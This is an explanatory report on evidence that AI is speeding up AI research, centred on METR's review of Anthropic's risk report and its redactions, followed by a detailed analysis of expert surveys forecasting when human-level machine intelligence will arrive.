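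Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If so, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output in every model he tried. But AI often writes longer code than a person would, and people are less careful with code that takes them no effort. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. He notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

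One reader of Kwa's note described the opposite experience at work, where easier coding let the team test more product ideas but didn't help it find good ones more often. If the same is true of AI research, experiments will increase much faster than discoveries.

The way a survey asks about productivity can also affect the answer. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of data in a few minutes instead of days, but that speedup may be worth very little if they would never have built the display without AI.

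### What controlled trials found

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because they measure the time people actually take. METR (2025) studied experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had made them faster.

This result is now a poor guide to how much AI speeds up programming, because the trial used tools from early 2025 and the programmers knew their own code so well that they had less to gain from help than most people would. The more lasting lesson is that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, which is a good reason to distrust a quick poll.

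METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. The new data, discussed in its February 2026 progress report, suggested a speed-up. But many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. A trial will understate the benefit of AI if the people who benefit most refuse to take part, or don't submit the tasks on which it would help most. METR therefore began looking for better methods.

METR doubts surveys whether their answers suggest fast or slow progress. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were crude and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk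 from that model was very low.

### What Anthropic redacted and how people responded

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes much of the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Without it, readers can't judge for themselves whether progress is likely to accelerate further.

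METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly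 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

That analysis was to cover Anthropic's position under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. The policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

1. Overall progress in capabilities is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
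2. AI's work on research, and not growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

By the time it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development, so the date has practical consequences.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. From one indicator in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but said they might already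 have crossed the threshold.

Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

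Her reading is reasonable, but METR's estimate doesn't quite establish it. The policy refers to overall progress, while METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The baselines also differ, because the policy uses the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained before AI contributed much, and METR used a period that may have been unusually slow. METR's evidence is also consistent with a true speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, which would be well short of the threshold.

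Sceptics objected mainly to the missing evidence. One, quoted in Mother Jones, doubts that an intelligence explosion is likely and wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

Some critics also questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. One of the assessment's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and said that its rules would now require a person in that position to withdraw. METR takes no money from AI companies, but some of its staff have close friends who work for them. METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration was unfavourable to the company. These ties do not show that the estimate is biased, but nobody else can yet repeat the analysis.

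Outside access has since become more regular. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal systems (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR still has no access to customer data or the design of the models.

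### The companies' own measures

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share doesn't measure speed. Even if Claude leads a quarter of the projects, the next model may arrive no sooner if the slowest ones still depend on people.

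In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. Yet people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an AI that can advance research on its own by March 2028.

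The success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. How much time this saves OpenAI depends on how long people spend giving instructions and checking the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and the person notices every failure and then does the whole task by hand.

| Agent's success rate | Average time with 20 minutes of instructions and checking | Average time with an hour of instructions and checking |
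|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2 hours 39 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| 46% | 1 hour 57 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| 80% | 56 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |

If checking takes an hour, an agent that succeeds 23% of the time slows the work down, and one that succeeds 46% of the time saves a little time. An agent needs a higher success rate to speed up a project much, so the slow growth that Naam found in the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents matters. In his reading, the agents have become more useful for long tasks that somebody is willing to check, but researchers can't yet rely on them for much more than they could in the summer.

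Independent tests of AI on complete research projects are rare. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Still, the outcome fits Anthropic's own description of a system that carries out experiments well but judges them badly.

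The most direct challenge to a general doubling is a study OpenAI published in November of how its models speed up AI research. The study had richer data than the public version of METR's report, according to Mother Jones. On a measure similar to the one METR used at Anthropic, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress, even though many of its staff used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day.

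The two results could both be right. Anthropic may have started from a slower pace, as METR suspected, or it may use AI more effectively than OpenAI does. The first explanation fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, and would mean that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. Either way, Anthropic's doubled pace is not yet good evidence that AI has doubled the pace of research elsewhere.

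## When do AI researchers expect human-level AI, according to surveys?

In the newest large survey, run by AI Impacts in December 2024, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. In surveys between 2016 and 2022, the date for a 50% chance was always in the early 2060s or just before. Researchers may well expect HLMI sooner now, because most of today's reasoning models came out after the 2024 survey and Anthropic's progress has sped up since then.

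### Surveys before ChatGPT

In 1972 Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI in Britain, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would be as intelligent as an adult human. Few expected this within ten years. The rest were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, so the median answer was about 2022.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a more detailed survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They wrote to 549 people, and 170 replied. Some respondents had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, some belonged to the Greek AI association, and 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean answer for a 50% chance was much later, 2081, because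 some people gave very distant years. About one in six answered "never" for the 90% chance.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first AI Impacts survey, a 2016 poll of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. About 21% of those contacted replied (352 people), and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. This is two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's date, but HLMI is a stricter standard because it requires machines to do every task, rather than most professions, and to do it more cheaply than people. The later date therefore doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

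In early 2017, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, ran a survey using Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of human-level AI, and experts still gave late dates. The median date for a 50% chance of reaching it was 2061 among 200 AI researchers and 2065 among 101 robotics researchers. Members of the public who took the same survey expected it decades sooner.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors again in late 2019, asking when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The respondents' combined forecast was 2060. The researchers also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, which distinguishes changes of opinion from changes in who responds. That group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could easily be due to chance.

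| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Milestone | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | – | Intelligence of an adult human | about 2022 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | HLMI | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 in AI, 101 in robotics | – | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
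| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 17% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | HLMI | 2042 |

The respondent numbers count everyone who took each survey. AI Impacts asks each person only some of the questions to keep the survey short, and 1,714 people answered the HLMI question in 2023.

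The surveys from 2016 to 2022 produced surprisingly similar forecasts, given how much their definitions differ. But three of the four drew their respondents from authors at the same two conferences, so those three are more like repeated measurements of one group's opinion than independent confirmation.

### How AI Impacts gets one date from many people

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, whether these were years or probabilities, and then averages the curves. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that HLMI arrives about t years from now is proportional to:

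t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

When k is above 1, the first factor makes arrival in the next few months unlikely. The second factor makes the probability fade in the distant future. A larger θ stretches the curve to later years. A computer looks for the k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the respondent's three points, though a curve with only two parameters usually can't pass through all three exactly.

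Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10% chance of HLMI within 3 years, a 50% chance within 10 and a 90% chance within 23. Ben's answers are 19, 60 and 140 years. A gamma curve with a k of 2 fits both of them well, with a θ of 6 for Anna and 36 for Ben. For that shape, the chance of HLMI within t years is:

1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

AI Impacts would work out this chance for Anna and Ben at every date and take the average.

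| Years after the survey | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 50% | 3% | 26% |
| 22 | 88% | 13% | 50% |
| 60 | over 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 108 | over 99% | 80% | 90% |

The combined date is 22 years away, which is earlier than 35, the average of Anna's 10 and Ben's 60. It is closer to Anna's date because she is much more certain about when HLMI will arrive. She is almost 100% sure it will arrive by year 22, while Ben thinks it will probably arrive later.

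Very late answers have a limited effect for the same reason. If Ben multiplied all his answers by ten, the average of the two medians would rise from 35 years to 305, but the combined date would move only from 22 years to 43.

The choice of a gamma curve matters most for respondents who think HLMI is far off and who gave probabilities for fixed dates. For example, a respondent might give HLMI a 5% chance of arriving within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 23% within 50. A gamma curve fitted to these answers reaches 50% after about 135 years. The respondent gave no estimate beyond 50 years, so that median comes mostly from the shape of the curve. Another family of curves could fit the same three answers and give a very different median.

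Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the AI Impacts data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and pointed out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement. The 2016 answers on the full automation of labour (FAOL) illustrate how much the method can matter. Among respondents who were asked for years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 100 years, or 2116, while the averaged curves gave 2136. Some of that difference may come from the other respondents, who were asked for probabilities instead of years.

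The 2022 survey has two published dates for a 50% chance of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported 2059, 37 years after the survey. Grace and colleagues later revised this to 2060 when they made small changes to the code and improved how they cleaned the data. Some accounts still use 2059, so they report a 12-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys instead of a 13-year one.

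### The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey from 12 June to 3 August, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It ran the next one from 5 to 24 October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the six years before the 2022 survey. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved further, from 2164 to 2116.

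The early end of the HLMI forecast hardly changed. Respondents in 2022 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029, and those in 2023 gave the same chance by 2027. The main change was that respondents in 2023 thought HLMI was much more likely to arrive in the 2030s and 2040s.

AI Impacts highlighted two large changes in forecasts for narrower milestones. Respondents expected AI to be able to replace AI researchers about 25 years earlier than respondents had a year before. They also expected AI to be able to write a *New York Times* bestseller by about 2030, which cut the expected wait by more than half. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown visible progress in both kinds of work, since they could write long passages of prose and working code.

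But most of the forecasts for individual tasks changed little. AI Impacts asked about 32 identical tasks in both years. It defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average move of one year earlier. Respondents already expected most of these tasks to be feasible within about ten years, so the dates had little room to move earlier.

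HLMI also depends on the hardest tasks. In 2023 respondents thought 33 of 39 tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The exceptions included proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, which they expected AI to be able to do in 22 years, and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, which they expected in 19. A machine that could do everything else on the list would still not be HLMI. The expected date for HLMI could therefore change a lot while the date for the average task changed little, if researchers became more optimistic about the tasks they had expected AI to do last.

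The comparison with 2016 is more surprising. Of 18 tasks in that year's survey, respondents in later years gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for only 3. They also expected AI to take longer to replace truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, although they expected it to replace AI researchers sooner. So researchers did not simply become more optimistic about everything between 2016 and 2023. (Whether the tasks then arrived on time is a separate matter.)

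The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the previous one, but a larger sample makes a result less noisy and doesn't by itself push the date in one direction. The 13-year shift would be misleading if the new respondents were a different kind of researcher. AI Impacts had added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, to the original two venues, NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new and original venues had similar opinions.

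Chance is also an unlikely explanation. For the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues tested the difference with a method that is not very sensitive to extreme answers. If researchers' views had not changed, a difference that large would appear in about one in 10,000 pairs of surveys. The half of the 2023 respondents who gave the later dates had a combined forecast of 34 years until HLMI, which was still shorter than the 37 years for all 2022 respondents combined.

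Researchers had changed their expectations, or at least the kind who answer such surveys had. The timing makes it very plausible that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the reason, but the surveys can't prove it, because AI Impacts did not ask people why they chose their dates. Respondents also reported faster progress in their own work. In 2023, 60% said that their area of AI had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half.

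Grace and colleagues also calculated a date indirectly, by asking people how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If somebody started five years ago and thinks the field has covered a fifth of the distance, the rest would take 20 years at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, or 2042, compared with the 24 years that people gave when asked about HLMI directly. This calculation ignores any acceleration, which would make the date earlier, but it also concerns single areas of AI, and HLMI needs all of them.

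Respondents were less sure about what would happen after HLMI. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent saw about an even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. But the median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was only 10% within two years of HLMI, and 60% within 30 years.

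### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies (10%). After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained, the number in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

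The date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2098, 18 years earlier than in the 2023 survey but still 56 years after the HLMI date.

The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight years of that drop reflect the passage of time. The expected date also moved 19 years earlier, with nearly all of that shift occurring since 2022.

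The five-year shift is less certain than the earlier 13-year one. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, so a change in who replied could explain part of it. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at academic conferences. But the shift is in the same direction as the earlier one, and the two surveys asked for the same kind of forecast from people who had published in the same six venues.

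The bigger problem with the 2042 date is that it is old. When the researchers answered, OpenAI had just released the full version of o1, and the best scores on the hardest mathematics benchmarks were still very low. The researchers had not seen GPT-5, the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, or METR's evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Many would probably give a different date today.

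Two changes in a row, both in a period of unusually visible progress, are too few to establish a trend in people's opinions, so extending the trend is not a reliable way to estimate that date. The forecast moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys, and at that speed it would have reached about 2033 by December 2026. The same method would have failed badly in 2022, because the date had barely moved for six years and the method would have predicted little change.

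### Do researchers think current methods are enough?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Among respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics often cite this result as evidence that AGI is far away.

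A researcher can doubt that scaling current methods will produce human-level AI and still see a 50% chance of it by 2042, because she may expect somebody to find better methods. Suppose she gives current methods a 20% chance of producing it by 2042 and, if they fail, gives a new method a 40% chance of doing so by then. Her total is 20% + 80% × 40%, or 52%. She would tell AAAI that scaling was unlikely to work and tell AI Impacts that human-level AI by 2042 was about as likely as not.

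The AAAI result is a stronger objection to forecasts that scaling alone will produce AGI within a few years, since a new method would take time to find and develop. But the 76% is a share of people and doesn't measure how confident each person was, so it would include someone who gave scaling a 30% chance. The term "current approaches" is also vague. A researcher who took it to mean larger pretrained models might count reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a new method, while another would call it more scaling. Much of the progress since 2024 came from that kind of training.

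A small poll from October 2026 suggests that some researchers expect a breakthrough soon. The online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained to do.

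| When will AGI arrive? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% |

The remaining 30% or so gave later dates or no date. In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Since 66% said AGI existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18% must have given that answer and also said it needed a breakthrough.

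The poll is much too weak to replace the AI Impacts date. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random from all AI researchers, each percentage could easily be wrong by up to 10 points. The poll accepted anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, even one that had not been peer-reviewed. Its definition of AGI is far easier to meet than the definition of HLMI. Respondents also answered a month after OpenAI had announced the "AGI era", so some may have applied the term "AGI" to systems they were already using.

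## Why do survey answers change with the wording and the sample?

Few AI researchers seem to have a settled date for human-level AI, so their answers depend heavily on how a survey words the question. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task and got a date of 2042. When it asked about every job, the date was 2098. The choice of respondents and the method of averaging also affect the date, but by years rather than decades, as far as anyone has been able to check.

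### Every task and every job

The first of these milestones is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the second is full automation of labour (FAOL). In all four AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for FAOL was decades later than the date for HLMI.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
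| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents got the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, so no researcher had to give both dates. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 the FAOL question, so the FAOL group is very unlikely to have been much more sceptical to begin with.

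The two dates are hard to reconcile. A nurse's job consists of tasks such as taking blood, noticing that a patient has got worse and deciding whom to see first. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the whole job, so FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI. It could arrive first, because some tasks belong to no occupation and FAOL only requires that somebody could build the machines.

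The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) has narrowed since 2022, but only because respondents now expect both sooner. In each of the last three surveys, the expected wait for FAOL was about four times as long as the wait for HLMI.

### Possible explanations for the gap

The definitions differ less than some accounts suggest, because AI Impacts' version of HLMI covers every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the HLMI in these surveys as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical person, but that definition comes from a different survey. Under that other definition, a gap of decades would be unsurprising, since the last few professions could take much longer to automate than the rest.

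Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted, but this difference is too small to explain the gap. In the combined 2023 forecasts, HLMI had slightly more than a 50% chance of arriving by 2051, while FAOL had only a 20% chance. For the missing assumption to account for that, respondents would have had to put the chance of a disaster preventing full automation by 2051 at about 60%, since 40% of 50% is 20%.

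Respondents may not have taken "every task" literally. In 2023 their date for HLMI was 2047, but they gave later dates for AI solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, which is itself a task, and for AI replacing surgeons and AI researchers. Many of them probably pictured HLMI as a machine better than people at nearly everything, which would make their date too early for HLMI as the survey defined it.

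The questions that came before FAOL probably led respondents to give it a later date. AI Impacts first asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. The question about all occupations came last. So the FAOL group, unlike the HLMI group, had just been prompted to think hard about the most difficult case. They most often named occupations in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and health care (56).

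Changes between surveys fit this explanation. Among people whom AI Impacts asked to answer in years, the average wait for the last occupation fell by about 32 years between 2022 and 2023, after analysts trimmed the extreme answers. The wait for FAOL fell by about 38 years and the wait for HLMI by only 12. This is weak evidence, because anyone who thought clearly about FAOL would link it to the last occupation without a prompt. The order of the questions also can't explain everything, since respondents had already given late dates for surgeons and AI researchers before they were asked about the last occupation.

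Some people may resist the idea that machines could take over all human work. Adamczewski found that, for 2080 and 2100, one large group gave FAOL a probability near zero and another gave it a probability near 100%, while opinions on HLMI never divided so sharply. At least 15% of the people who estimated the chance of FAOL within 50 years put it at zero.

But very few respondents ruled out FAOL forever. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, so fewer than 1% of those respondents could have said "never". These few also can't explain the median answer, which put a 50% chance of FAOL 70 years away, compared with 20 years for HLMI.

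The main causes of the gap therefore seem to be a loose reading of "every task" and the questions that came before the one about FAOL. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it. A future survey could easily test the effect of the earlier questions by asking some people about FAOL without them.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Somebody with a clear forecast in mind would give consistent answers whether a survey asked for years or for probabilities, but the two halves of AI Impacts' sample, which each got one of these wordings, disagree. These were the median answers in 2023, before anyone fitted curves to them:

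| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People asked to name the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing typically chose one 20 years away. Those asked for probabilities gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. After curve fitting, the combined forecasts still differed by a factor of two, at 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so one unusual sample does not explain the difference.

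The effect also appears with much more concrete milestones. In 2023, some respondents estimated the chance that the work of shop assistants would be automated by 2043, and their median answer was 50%. Others were asked to name the year by which that chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of them gave a year before 2043.

The questions might cause this in two ways. Asking for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely implies that it will become that likely, which may make people more confident that it will happen. Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest that 40 years is a long but reasonable time, so an unsure respondent gives a low probability for 10 years and 50% for 40. The surveys can't show which effect matters more, or whether the answers to either wording reflect what people really believe.

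Such effects can be far larger for less familiar questions. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers know their subject better and are more used to numbers, so they may be less suggestible, but a factor of two is still large.

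The 2023 survey's published HLMI date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers with equal weight, which is a sensible but arbitrary choice. The date would have been 2040 if everyone had been asked for years, and 2057 if everyone had been asked for probabilities.

### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts' surveys had response rates of 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, which are normal for surveys of this size. The median response rate across 199 online surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Still, when nine in ten people don't answer, the results could be badly wrong if people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to respond.

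AI Impacts tried to attract people who had no special interest in the subject. In 2023 it first offered 1,003 researchers $50 to take part and another 1,003 nothing. The group offered money replied at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts paid everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Recipients could still work out more from the links to earlier, well-publicized surveys.

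Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These differences distort the combined HLMI date only if the people who didn't respond expect a different date from those who did, and most of the characteristics had no clear relationship with people's forecasts. The main exception was region, as respondents who did their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of the people who gave an HLMI forecast and reported where they had studied. If their true share was about 46%, as the lower response rate in Asia suggests, the combined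 date should be earlier by somewhat less than a year.

Respondents were also not mostly enthusiasts or campaigners, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. But this makes their answers less valuable, because most of them were giving a quick opinion on a question outside their daily work. That would help to explain why the wording matters so much.

These checks can't detect people who were never invited, such as researchers at leading AI companies who, as Portfolio notes, now publish less in the survey's six venues. These researchers may well expect HLMI earlier, since they see models months before anyone else.

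Adding company researchers to the survey would move the combined date by only a few years. If one in ten respondents in 2023 had been a company researcher who was certain that HLMI would arrive by 2030, the averaged curve would have reached 50% around 2044 instead of 2047, because the other respondents' average would have needed to reach only about 44%. Equal weighting is a more serious problem, since somebody who has worked with an unreleased model counts no more than somebody who has never used a coding agent.

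Samples of people who chose to specialise in AGI give earlier dates. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) summarise their respondents' median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence as around 2040 to 2050. The median was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. The conference-goers may have known more about the question, but people who think AGI is far away also have less reason to attend a conference about it.

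Respondents to the AI Futures Project's yearly forecasting survey are an even more selected group. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median for HLMI was 2030. The survey defines HLMI as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. The dates alone don't show how much of the difference from AI Impacts' 2042 comes from the easier definition, the respondents or the later date of the survey.

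### How much the statistics matter

Analysts make several choices when they turn raw survey answers into a published forecast date. In the report behind AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Adamczewski recalculated the results to find out which choices mattered.

The choice of curve made little difference to the combined forecast, although some of AI Impacts' gamma curves fitted people's answers poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski tried several other families of curves, including flexible ones that pass exactly through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, so the bad ones barely affected the average.

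Taking the median of the probabilities at each date instead of the mean has a larger effect, mainly on the range. Suppose five people give HLMI a chance of 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90% by some early date. The mean is about 28%, but the median, or middle answer, is 5%. For a much later date they say 20%, 80%, 95%, 99% and 100%, so the mean is about 79% and the median is 95%. A curve of medians therefore starts lower and finishes higher than a curve of means. The two cross in the middle, so the date for a 50% chance changes little.

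Adamczewski prefers medians but has very low confidence that they are better. Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If one forecast is 10% and the other falls from 1% to 0.1%, the average falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, while the geometric method's result falls from 3.2% to 1%. Adamczewski could not use this method for the headline result because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can decide the result.

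Combining HLMI and FAOL changed the 50% date the most. Adamczewski treated them as two wordings of one question, gave them equal weight and used medians with the flexible curves.

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

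(The FAOL median here is six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The argument for combining the two forecasts into one date is that people can otherwise pick whichever they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic articles that cited the survey. Six reported only the HLMI forecast, one reported both, and the other 13 reported neither. Readers of most of these articles would not learn that a slightly different question had produced a date 69 years later.

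One could object that 2073 is nobody's forecast, since it combines answers to two different questions. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines answers from people who named years with answers from people who named probabilities, even though these also differ greatly. That is fair, but if the run-up to the FAOL question made people too pessimistic, the combined date keeps part of that distortion. The 2073 date is a reason not to rely on 2047, but there is no strong reason to think it is more accurate.

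Researchers disagree widely, whichever way their answers are averaged. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automating all tasks or jobs by 2048 at between 1% and 60%. Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

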